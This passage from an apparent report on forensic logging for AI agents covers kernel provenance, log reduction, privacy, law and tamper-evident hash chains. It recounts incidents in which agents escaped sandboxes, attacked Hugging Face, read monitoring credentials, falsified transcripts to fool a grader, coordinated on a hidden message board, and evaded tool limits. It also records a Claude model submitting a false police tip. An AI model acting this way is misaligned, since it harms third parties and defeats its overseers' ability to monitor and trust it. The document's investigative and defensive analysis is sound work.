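Sometimes the agent is on another machine too. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a study of how to find unapproved agents on company computers, gives the example of GitHub's cloud coding agent, which edits files and runs tests on a remote machine and leaves no trace on the developer's laptop. The study's Windows detector also missed agents running inside WSL 2, a Linux virtual machine on the same computer. An investigator would need a separate recorder inside the virtual machine, because it has its own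 kernel.

Even the destination of a connection can be unclear, because many unrelated services share the addresses of a content-delivery network, a company that passes on traffic for other websites. Canale and Soulis could identify a model provider behind such a network only for the one to five minutes that Windows kept the lookup of the provider's name in its cache. A kernel record that contained only the address would be ambiguous in the same way, so saving name lookups as they happen would help.

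Kernel records also leave a semantic gap, since even a full copy of a web page would not show how the model interpreted it. *AARM* does not let vendors claim compliance based on kernel monitoring alone, because some of its decisions depend on the user's request and the earlier conversation.

### Storage and log reduction

Recording a whole machine produces a lot of data. In a three-minute run of the mail server test, sysdig wrote 9 GB, the audit daemon 26 GB and CamFlow 41 GB. Ordinary use produces far less. *On the Forensic Validity of Approximated Audit Logs* (Michael, Mink and colleagues, 2020) cites about 1 GB a day for a workstation and 3 to 33 GB for a web server. At 1 GB a day, 1,000 workstations would still fill 90 terabytes in three months. Companies often delete such logs after a few days, but many intrusions are discovered only months later.

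Ordinary compression loses no data, and it reduced eAudit's log of the mail server test from 430 to 141 MB. To save more space, researchers have developed methods that remove events an investigator supposedly does not need. Michael and colleagues tested several of these methods on DARPA's THEIA data to measure the savings, and on six staged attacks to see how much evidence survived. The last column shows what share of the information-flow events each method kept.

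| Method | What it removes | Reduction in log size | Evidence kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Causality-preserving reduction | Repeated events that carry nothing new | 23% | 100% |
| Garbage collection | Events that concern only things that no longer exist | 38% | At least 91% |
| LogApprox | File activity typical of the program | 65% | 36% in the worst case |
| Dependence-preserving reduction, two versions | Events that do not change which files and processes a search finds | 85% and 91% | 6% to 17% in the two worst cases |

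The safest method of reducing the records saves the least space. For example, it removes the record of a second write to a file if the process has read nothing since the first. Garbage collection kept most of the evidence in these attacks, but Michael and colleagues warn that it may delete signs of data theft because network connections are short-lived. In the token leak, the connection to the storage server would have closed once the backup finished.

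LogApprox, the team's own method, did better on another of their measures, which counts only events that are unusual for the program. It kept 100% of those events. This helps if the theft looks unusual, but an agent that steals a file with an everyday command could leave much of its evidence among the typical events.

Dependence-preserving reduction is more useful to investigators than its low scores suggest. Hossain, Wang and colleagues designed it to keep far fewer events while still letting a search find the right files and processes (*Dependence-Preserving Data Compaction for Scalable Forensic Analysis*). Michael and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers identified an attack in a log reduced this way. An investigator could probably still learn that the token reached the storage server. The reduced log might not show how many times it went there, which would matter if the company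 had to report each transfer.

Combining methods may help, and *FAuST* (Inam, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) identifies some that work well together. A company could also keep the full log for a few weeks and a reduced one for a year, so that it has all the detail for an incident it discovers quickly and at least an outline of an older one.

### The privacy cost

Storing less would also reduce the harm if someone misused the log. eAudit saves the arguments and environment variables of each program that starts, up to a limit of 32, and these can include passwords. It does not save the contents of files, but file names and network addresses can still reveal a medical problem or a job search. The log covers everyone who uses the machine, including people who don't use an agent.

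Adding the agent's conversation makes the record even more sensitive. Bao and colleagues' system, AgentLoupe, copies readable prompts and replies in pieces of up to about 128 kilobytes. These can contain private messages, source code and anything else the user showed the agent.

Canale and Soulis's detector, by contrast, never reads content. It notifies users of any agent it finds and prompts them to acknowledge the notice. This seems a fair way to find out which agents a company has, but it would be little help in reconstructing a theft.

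A company cannot avoid the conflict by recording only the agent. The colleague's backup job uploaded the token, so a recorder would also have to cover the colleague's programs to capture the upload. The company can limit who may search the log, remove environment variables before storing it and delete it on a fixed schedule. It should also tell the colleague about the recorder.

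## How were real agent incidents reconstructed?

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had asked them to. OpenAI had been testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that involve exploiting weaknesses in software. Their sandboxes were supposed to keep them off the internet, but some agents got out through flaws in Artifactory, the service that supplied their software packages, and used login details that had leaked onto public websites.

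Hugging Face, OpenAI and a small outside team have each published a reconstruction. They worked from different records, so comparing the reconstructions shows how much each kind of record helped answer the investigator's four questions: what happened, what caused it, what data left and who is responsible.

### What Hugging Face recovered

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits the detection to a system that uses a language model to sort the company's security alerts. Several signals together revealed the attack.

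The agents had taken over a sandbox that somebody else was renting from Modal, a cloud provider, and directed the attack from there. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from this sandbox, a record that few victims get. According to the company's summary, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, investigators mapped the logged actions to shell commands and to answers submitted to the evaluation. They then matched the actions with Hugging Face's own platform logs, mainly from the machines that process datasets and from the interface that outside programs use.

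The resulting timeline covered about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that 7,677 of the actions occurred on 11 July, a Saturday.

This resembles the matching that AgentSight and ExecWeave attempt between a log of commands and a record of effects. Where an action reached Hugging Face, the investigators could check the two sources against each other. For a command that stayed inside the rented sandbox, they had only a log from a machine on which the agents had administrator rights. The total is a minimum, since it covers only the actions that Hugging Face could recover. The summary does not mention a provenance graph or any other kernel-level record.

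The reconstruction also depended partly on luck. An attacker trying to hide from Hugging Face could have deleted the logs in the sandbox, leaving the company with only its own records.

### Language models as log analysts

Hugging Face used analysis agents to examine 17,000 events from the intrusion. The agents built the timeline, listed the credentials that the intruders had touched and separated real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days.

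It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Running the model on its own machines also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from reaching another company. GLM-5.2 helped decipher most of the encrypted material the agents left behind.

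The reliability of this work depends on the task. A deciphered file is easy to check, because a failed attempt usually produces gibberish. A judgement that an action was a decoy is much harder to check, and Hugging Face gave no error rate for these judgements. If an analyst mistakes a real theft for a decoy, a stolen password may stay in use.

### One incident, two investigations

When Hugging Face published its disclosure, it did not know which model was behind the attack or who was running it. OpenAI had been looking at parts of the same activity for weeks. In August OpenAI published its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, from which most of these dates come:

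| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to a program scanning its research network. Responders trace the activity to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After Artifactory fails, responders find that someone has gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilds it, and cyber evaluations resume on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's production machines until Hugging Face cuts off their access |
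| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intruder reached OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI back to ExploitGym, and it starts shutting the evaluation down |
| 20 July | The two companies discover that they are investigating the same incident |

Hugging Face spent about a week investigating an attack by OpenAI's agents without knowing whose agents they were. The two companies were in contact about the intrusion on 17 July, but neither knew then that OpenAI's agents had carried it out. OpenAI's staff had been examining earlier stages of the agents' behaviour since June, but their inquiry into the 19 July alert overlapped with Hugging Face's investigation for only about a day.

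Matching details connected the OpenAI and Hugging Face investigations. The agents had stored files in an account on another company's service, and OpenAI preserved a copy. It found Hugging Face credentials in the files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two because its own investigators had found that the intruder had them. Hugging Face's evidence also included the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same storage account. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the point when OpenAI learned that it was responsible.

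This step didn't need a graph search, and one might not have helped, because the agents sent their traffic through other people's services. A trace from Hugging Face's machines would have ended at the rented sandbox. The companies might have found the connection on 17 July by exchanging lists of server names and accounts, if Hugging Face had found those names by then.

Missing records are a less convincing explanation for how the June alert was handled. Responders had already established that agents in an ExploitGym run were using Artifactory to pass messages and reach other parts of the network, and more detailed logs would only have added evidence of this. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of those messages even after the July outage.

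### What system-level telemetry did OpenAI use?

OpenAI's report describes no kernel-level provenance. It includes no process tree or record of system calls, and it does not mention investigators searching a provenance graph.

It does describe other kinds of system-level evidence. An unnamed cybersecurity monitoring tool flagged network scanning on 27 June and unusual requests involving accounts and permissions on 19 July. Investigators could date activity on Artifactory and on WebCache, a service that let some agents reach internet content. They also had the files from the storage account and the contents of the compromised Artifactory server. OpenAI used these sources to compile a table of events from 20 April to 20 July, timed to the minute. For example, the table puts the agents' first confirmed write to an outside platform at 20:04 UTC on 26 May.

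OpenAI may have had kernel records that it did not describe. Its monitoring tool used unspecified sensors, and the report lists "additional host-level sensors" among the improvements made afterwards, which suggests that some existed before. The report does not make clear whether these sensors recorded processes and files, or whether anyone used them to reconstruct the attack.

Any such records would have needed protection from the agents. On 9 July, two days before the break-in at Hugging Face, two agents separately gained administrator rights in the virtual machine that contained their sandbox. A recorder inside that virtual machine would have been open to tampering from then on. A recorder in the software underneath, like the one BackTracker used in 2003, would have been better protected. On 19 July, other agents read 956 secrets from an OpenAI storage service, including credentials for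 the monitoring tool's sensors. OpenAI does not report that the agents used these credentials to interfere with the monitoring, but an investigator would have to check.

The agents had replaced a trusted software image in Artifactory's cache with their own version. OpenAI says it found no evidence that any other workload ran the replacement. With a provenance graph, OpenAI could have checked this by tracing forward from the replacement image, but it does not say in its report which records it searched.

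Artifactory's own records would also have been weak evidence of which agent did what, because many workloads used the same login until early July. An entry under that login could have come from any of them.

### Six days with the transcripts

METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices over three visits. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' full reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had left for one another on an improvised message board inside Artifactory. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

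Nobody could read all this in six days, so the team used roughly $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI to have AI agents, which it calls "often-unreliable", search and classify the material. The analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. An unrelated model would still have been preferable, even though the other model, which OpenAI used only for internal research, did most of the damage.

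Wijk and colleagues acknowledge gaps in their reconstruction. Their data lacked a small fraction of the agents' messages and actions, and agents had also communicated on other boards. The team had to reconstruct the times in its charts. When a container reset, the agent's transcript lost its most recent entries. Many agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and the team never learned why.

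OpenAI also agreed the scope in advance. The scope excluded the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, the full extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's response. The company could remove non-public information from the published text. The investigators say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

The investigators' understanding changed as they received more data. At first they thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was a name used by an agent that had been assigning work to hundreds of others. They had made this mistake despite having a complete copy of the messages, which were long strings of capitals and abbreviations that agents had written for each other.

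### Falsified transcripts

Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined (at least 96), all on a small scale.

That percentage comes from transcripts of agents that had used the message board, where they shared ideas for deceiving the evaluation, so it does not apply to agents in general. The true share among those agents is probably somewhat higher, because the investigators found some cases by other means that the automated search had missed. They also could not rule out more extensive, better-hidden falsification.

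In the observed cases, the agents wrote that they wanted to fool an automated grader, and none wrote of deceiving human investigators. This difference matters for judging the models, but either way, anyone using the transcript as evidence is relying on a record that contains a false entry.

OpenAI's report states that no attempt OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. However, Wijk and colleagues write that in the transcripts OpenAI gave them, agents had altered outputs. Both accounts could be right if OpenAI keeps a separate log for its graders and monitors, but the report does not describe one. It is safer for an outside investigator to assume that a transcript from such a run may be wrong in places.

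Sending each entry immediately to a locked server would not have solved this problem, because the server would have preserved entries that were already false. Independent recorders like those Vispute and Kadam propose could have exposed the false entries, but only if the agents could not reach the recorders.

The agents' written reasoning, which they seemed uninterested in disguising, helped the investigators somewhat. OpenAI likewise found that the models discussed their attempts at deception very openly in their reasoning. A tool-call log without the reasoning would have contained the same false outputs but few of the clues.

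### Three answers to the same questions

The table compares how far each investigation got with the four questions.

| Question | Hugging Face | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What happened? | About 17,600 actions in the sandbox and on its platform | The route from OpenAI's sandboxes to Hugging Face, and the earlier warning signs | How the agents organised themselves, mostly from 7 to 13 July |
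| What caused it? | A motive inferred from the agents' actions | Software flaws, leaked credentials, unsolvable tasks and habits learned in training | The reasons that agents wrote down |
| What data left? | Five customer datasets accessed, plus records of search queries | Four private code repositories, production credentials and benchmark files | Outside the agreed scope |
| Who is responsible? | Unknown until 20 July | Two OpenAI models in an OpenAI evaluation | About 700 agents; staff decisions outside the scope |

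The two accounts differ on the agents' motive. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to their test. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that they mainly wanted clues about how the test was scored. Many of the agents already believed that their tasks were impossible. They had a way to produce the right answer without solving the task, but they thought the grader would read their transcripts and reject it. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so a mistaken belief partly motivated the attack.

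A search of Hugging Face's private datasets fits either explanation, and investigators could not have decided between them from a record of files and connections. The agents' written reasoning is imperfect evidence, but their work on the message board is consistent with it. They spent days on projects to deceive the grader before the attack, and the attack grew out of one of those projects.

OpenAI's report still describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions. It does offer good evidence about why agents turned to cheating. No model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board came from that group. This strongly suggests that unsolvable tasks pushed agents towards cheating. Running the same model again on tasks it could solve would test this directly.

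The outside investigators could not run that test because they had no access to the research model that led the attack. OpenAI told them that its own researchers had none either. The company had cut off access to contain the danger, which was a reasonable precaution, but it left the investigators with only records of the model to study.

Hugging Face also had trouble telling how many agents were attacking it. Its July summary refers to "the agent", but Wijk and colleagues counted about 700. The rented sandbox was the base for the whole campaign, so to Hugging Face, the work of many agents would have appeared to come from one place.

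The investigators had better evidence than usual about the stolen data because the agents left copies where the companies could inspect them. Compromised machines at Hugging Face sent results back through a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site. A kernel record on one of those machines would have shown a connection to the company's own service, which would have raised little suspicion. The files in the dataset showed what the machines had sent.

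### Anthropic looks for incidents nobody had reported

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own evaluations for similar cases. On 30 July it announced that Claude models had broken into real systems three times. A misconfigured test environment, built by an outside partner, had connected the models to the internet. In one case Claude published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed within about an hour, and obtained a security company's credentials. Fortune (2026) reported that none of the affected organisations had noticed before Anthropic told them.

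Anthropic therefore had no victim's investigation to match with its own, and had to find the incidents in its transcripts. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the event. For the July search, Anthropic used AI agents to review about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access.

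That search missed a fourth intrusion, from January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had overlooked a set of transcripts with internet access, which staff found in August while preparing material for METR. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious.

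The second search found all four cases again, which is some evidence that it worked, but four cases are too few to estimate how many it might miss. A record of outgoing connections from the test machines would have shown directly which tests had been online and made the first search much smaller. Anthropic may not have had such a record, since the partner ran the environment. Anthropic says it has been expanding host-level monitoring on its own infrastructure.

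Transcripts were good evidence of what Claude did in these cases but left doubt about why. The prompt had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Claude then saw signs that the systems were real, but it may have interpreted them in a way that let it carry on. Anthropic planned to investigate this by rerunning the models with small changes to the environment and examining their internal states. The investigators at OpenAI could not do this with the main model.

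In another case, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of a hacking test in which the institute had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that this happened in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. Anthropic could examine those nine transcripts closely because the institute had already identified the relevant runs.

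### The false police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October 2026, reviews less serious behaviour and groups the cases into four kinds. Claude had run commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic left out the organisations' names and many details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so outsiders can check little of its account.

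A log can record what an agent asked for without fully identifying it, as in the link-shortening cases. The tool call's argument contains the short address, so an investigator would need the tool's result, or a record of the connections the tool made, to learn which site the agent reached.

The sensitive form belonged to the Philadelphia police. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page described an unsolved killing and asked for information. Claude submitted a made-up account of seeing someone in the area who matched the description, though the site gave no description of a suspect.

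Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that neither the company nor the police knew about it until then, because the police department's notification email had gone to spam. The police had not passed the tip on for investigation. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

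The investigator could answer most questions from the transcript. It contained the false statement, showed that no stolen data had left, and pointed to a likely cause. According to Anthropic's review, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive. They did not prohibit sending forms. Responsibility is also fairly clear, since Anthropic chose the task, wrote the instructions and gave the model access to live websites. The transcript cannot settle what the company owed the police, or how soon, because those are matters of law and policy.

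A kernel record would have helped very little, because the connection that carried the false statement would have looked like an ordinary page visit. The useful record had existed since the night of the test, but nobody at Anthropic found it for ten weeks. The company has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

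## What records does accountability require?

To hold someone accountable for what an agent did, other people must be able to question and check that person's account. After the token leak, the company might have to show a customer, a regulator or a court what happened and who authorised it. Any of them would want a way to check both answers without having to trust the company.

| Need | Records that serve it | In the token leak |
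| --- | --- | --- |
| Show what happened | Tool-call log, kernel provenance graph, logs of remote services | The call to `make test`, the token's route to the storage server, any later download |
| Show who authorised it | Approvals, the permissions in force at the time, the agent's identity | The developer's approval of `make test`, the decision to let agents use developers' accounts, the colleague's backup settings |
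| Let an outsider check | Tamper-evident logs, copies held elsewhere, a right of access | A fingerprint of the log that an auditor received before any dispute began |

### Recording who authorised an action

*Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* (Goli, 2026) argues that software outside the model should decide whether to allow each action and record the decision. The record should include the policy version, the information the software used and any human approval. The version matters because policies change, so today's policy doesn't prove what the agent was allowed to do on the day of the token leak. Goli also wants each agent to have a named owner and its own identity, which the agent in the leak lacked.

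An approval can also cover less than it seems to. The developer approved `make test`, but somebody else may have added the package to the project, and the company let agents run where they could read the token. A record containing only the developer's click would make one person look responsible for all these decisions.

Even a complete authorisation record can mislead. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other national cyber agencies, gives the example of a purchasing agent. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's broad access, changes contracts and approves payments. The audit logs look legitimate because every action carries a trusted agent's identity. If the tool ran on a monitored machine, a kernel record might show which process sent the requests, so an investigator would want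 both the authorisation record and the kernel record.

### Why a causal trace does not settle responsibility

A provenance graph could connect the leaked token to the package's script, the harness and the backup job, but responsibility also depends on what each person or company knew, could have prevented and had agreed to do.

The package's author might have written the script to steal tokens, or to save the token so that later builds run faster, with documentation warning users to keep the cache private. The graphs could be identical in both cases, because the same processes could read and write the same files at the same times. The author is a thief in the first case, but in the second much of the fault may lie with the company that ignored the warning.

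A graph also leaves out things that people failed to do. If the company never gave the agent a restricted account, no event records the omission. The colleague may have opened the storage server to outsiders months before the oldest surviving kernel record. An investigator would need other evidence to judge each party's part:

| Party | What an investigator needs to know | Where to look |
| --- | --- | --- |
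| User (the developer who asked for the fix) | What they requested and approved | Transcript and approval record |
| Deployer (the company using the agent) | What access it allowed and which warnings it received | Permission settings, old policies, security reviews |
| Tool maker (the package's author) | What the script was meant to do and what the author disclosed | Source code, release history, documentation |
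| Model developer | Whether it knew of a tendency to run risky commands and warned customers | Test results, earlier incident reports, customer notices |

The joint guidance describes a harder case, in which several agents plan, retrieve information and carry out a payment. If the payment is wrong, it may be difficult to identify which component or design choice caused the error. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend deciding in advance who owns the risk and who is accountable for errors. In separate guidance, the Australian Government asks for named people to be accountable, backed by records that people can review and audit. An investigator would then know whom to question, though naming someone as accountable would not necessarily bind a court.

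### The law in December 2026

The main logging rules in the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) do not apply yet. The incident-reporting laws in California and New York cover developers of frontier models, the most capable general AI models.

| Rule | Main duty | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU, Article 12 | High-risk AI systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
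| EU, Article 19 | Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months | The same dates |
| EU, Article 26 | Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months | The same dates |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

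None of these rules explicitly demands system-level records.

The European dates come from the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a European Union regulation that amended the Act in July. The earlier date covers systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as screening job applicants. The later one covers AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A coding agent that fixes tests would not usually count as high-risk.

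*Article 12* sets out what the logs are for, including identifying risks and monitoring the system in use. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising people by their faces at a distance. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The list covers part of the authorisation record but no processes or files.

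A regulator could argue that an agent able to run commands needs kernel records, because a tool-call log would miss some of the risks that Article 12 is meant to reveal. The article's text doesn't settle this. Technical standards might, but delays in preparing them were one of the EU's reasons for amending the Act.

According to activeMind.legal's *Article 19*, a provider must keep the logs that its AI system generates automatically, to the extent that it controls them. Deployers have a similar duty under Article 26. A separate kernel recorder on the developer's machine is arguably not part of the AI system, so the company might comply with both articles without keeping the one record that revealed the theft.

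The European Union has also given its AI Office stronger powers over the operators it supervises. The office can order an operator to explain its systems, give access to them and retain data, and can appoint outside experts and auditors. It can fine an operator that disobeys. These powers would help in an investigation, but an order to retain data does not help if the relevant logs were never made.

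California and New York ask for reports about incidents rather than the underlying logs. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* sets out California's deadlines, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes New York's law. According to IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance, a New York report must include the date, why the incident qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a frontier model. A developer could write such a report from a tool-call log alone.

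These laws would not cover the token leak. A California State Assembly analysis from before the bill passed describes catastrophic risks as causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. New York's deadline may also be too short for a full reconstruction, since Hugging Face and OpenAI took four days after the public disclosure just to discover that they were investigating the same incident. A short first report followed by a fuller one would suit such cases better.

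### Auditors and official guidance

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic promised more than these laws require when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, though the accord creates no new legal requirements. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee that receives reports from all of them.

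*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed in December that each would form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December, and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The auditors' job is to assess whether the controls work, but the published commitments do not specify which records they will receive, which could limit what they find. The accord asks companies to ensure their models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways. An auditor who received only tool-call logs could not fully check this.

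The joint guidance that CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced on 1 May comes closer to recommending system-level evidence. It advises monitoring an agent's internal processes as well as its inputs and outputs, and using several independent systems to compare the agent's reports with system logs. It also warns that tools may operate outside the agent's monitoring boundary, as the package's script did.

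Another recommendation is to keep agents from writing to their own logs. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an insider asks an agent that installs software updates to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. The agencies advise holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it.

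The guidance is voluntary and does not prescribe a kernel provenance graph. A company could follow much of it by comparing tool-call logs with ordinary server logs, but those logs would not show that the script read the token.

### What should investigators receive?

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes that developers and deployers keep information for investigators and provide it on request. The paper lists activity logs, system documentation, access to the system, and information about the agent's tools. It divides possible causes of an incident into the system itself (such as its training data), its circumstances (such as a malicious instruction), and the agent's reasoning (such as misunderstanding a request). For the token leak, information about the tools would matter most, because the theft happened inside a tool.

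METR wants investigators to have much more than records. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes its July 2026 proposal. Companies would track incidents systematically, and independent researchers would lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. The researchers would be able to:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour;
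- read complete transcripts, or use the original environments to reconstruct what happened;
- interview staff;
- search the training data for similar incidents.

Running the model would let an investigator test an explanation, for example that unsolvable tasks pushed OpenAI's agents towards cheating. METR also suggests ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data to find out how that data affected the model's behaviour. These tests would be expensive because they require retraining a model without that data.

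METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests publishing basic facts from a narrower one sooner. It carries out such investigations itself, so it has some stake in the proposal. The case for access is still strong because the outside team at OpenAI could not run the model that led the attack.

METR's list, as The Decoder reports it, does not mention kernel records. An investigator with the original environment could add a recorder and run the agent again, but the agent might choose different commands, so the second run would show only what could have happened. To capture what the agent did in the incident, the recorder would have to be running at the time.

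### A three-entry hash chain

An outsider who receives a log also needs to know whether anyone has changed it. A common method uses a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a fixed-length number, or fingerprint. Each entry's fingerprint is calculated from its text and the previous entry's fingerprint:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ),

where *e*ᵢ is the entry, *H* is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data.

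A toy version, simple enough to calculate by hand, gives each entry a number that stands for its text. It starts with a fingerprint of 0. For each entry, it multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the entry's number and keeps the last two digits to get the new fingerprint.

| Entry | Number | Fingerprint | Fingerprint after someone changes entry 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. The agent requests `make test` | 14 | 14 | 14 |
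| 2. The developer approves | 52 | 50 | 59 |
| 3. The command exits with status zero | 30 | 80 | 43 |

Entry 2 gives 14 × 7 + 52 = 150, so its fingerprint is 50. Entry 3 gives 50 × 7 + 30 = 380, so its fingerprint is 80. Suppose someone later replaces the developer's name in entry 2, changing its number from 52 to 61. The fingerprint of entry 2 becomes 59, and the fingerprint of entry 3 becomes 43. An auditor who received the final fingerprint, 80, on the day of the session can tell that the log has changed.

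The toy version has only 100 possible fingerprints, so a forger could easily find a different entry that also has the fingerprint 80. SHA-256, a standard hash function, has 2²⁵⁶ possible fingerprints, and nobody has a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint.

Without the auditor's copy, the person who changed entry 2 could recalculate the later fingerprints and present a chain ending in 43 as the original. They could also delete entry 3 and present a valid two-entry chain ending in 50.

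A chain that passes the check can still be incomplete. This log never recorded the script reading the token, so the final fingerprint is 80 whether or not the script stole anything. The chain also cannot establish that an entry was true when it was logged. If an agent alters a command's output before the harness logs it, the chain protects the false output just as it would the real one.

### PunkGo and NovaFabric

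*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, a prototype that keeps a tamper-evident record of agents' actions on a person's own computer. Zhang argues that people are entitled to such a record, much as they have rights over data that companies hold about them. On a personal computer, there may be no outside company keeping a log.

PunkGo uses a Merkle tree instead of a simple chain. It hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one fingerprint, the root, remains. To prove that an entry belongs to the log, the owner provides the entry and one neighbouring fingerprint from each level of the tree. A log of 10,000 entries needs 14 levels, because 2¹³ is 8,192 and 2¹⁴ is 16,384. With 32 bytes per fingerprint, the proof takes

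14 × 32 = 448 bytes,

which matches the size that Zhang reports. With a simple chain, the outsider might have to recalculate thousands of fingerprints.

PunkGo can also hold a risky action until a person approves it, so one log can contain both the request and the approval. It handles about 400 actions per second, which is plenty for most tool calls but far too slow to record every kernel event in a busy build.

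PunkGo's central program, called a kernel, is separate from the operating system's kernel. Zhang's completeness guarantee covers actions that go through this program. For `make test`, PunkGo could record the request to run the command, but the package's script would read the token without sending PunkGo a request.

The guarantees also assume that nobody with administrator rights interferes. Such a person could stop PunkGo, edit its storage and build a new tree. Comparing the tree's root with copies held elsewhere would expose this, but PunkGo does not yet include a way to do this. Zhang also suggests running the program in a protected area of the processor, which has not been done yet.

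*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a more extensive recorder that saves each agent run as a folder of files, called a capsule, and can seal it with three kinds of proof. A digital signature ties the contents to the holder of a secret key. A timestamp shows that the capsule existed by a certain time. An entry in a Merkle log makes it harder to replace the capsule later unnoticed.

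NovaFabric reports separately whether a capsule is intact and whether its signer can be trusted. This matters in a dispute because someone could invent a run and sign it with a newly created key. The capsule would be intact, but the signature would not be useful evidence that the run took place.

By default, NovaFabric lets the agent continue if recording fails. This is sensible for a company that doesn't want a logging error to stop its work, but it means a sealed capsule may have gaps. An organisation could require a working recorder for its riskiest agents, such as those that make payments, and accept possible gaps for the rest.

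Seals can have faults. Until a release this year, NovaFabric's seal covered the contents of files in a capsule but not their names, so someone could presumably have swapped the names of two files without breaking the seal. Seyedkazemi Ardebili lists such limits and does not claim that exporting a capsule amounts to legal compliance.

### How long to keep records, and who may read them

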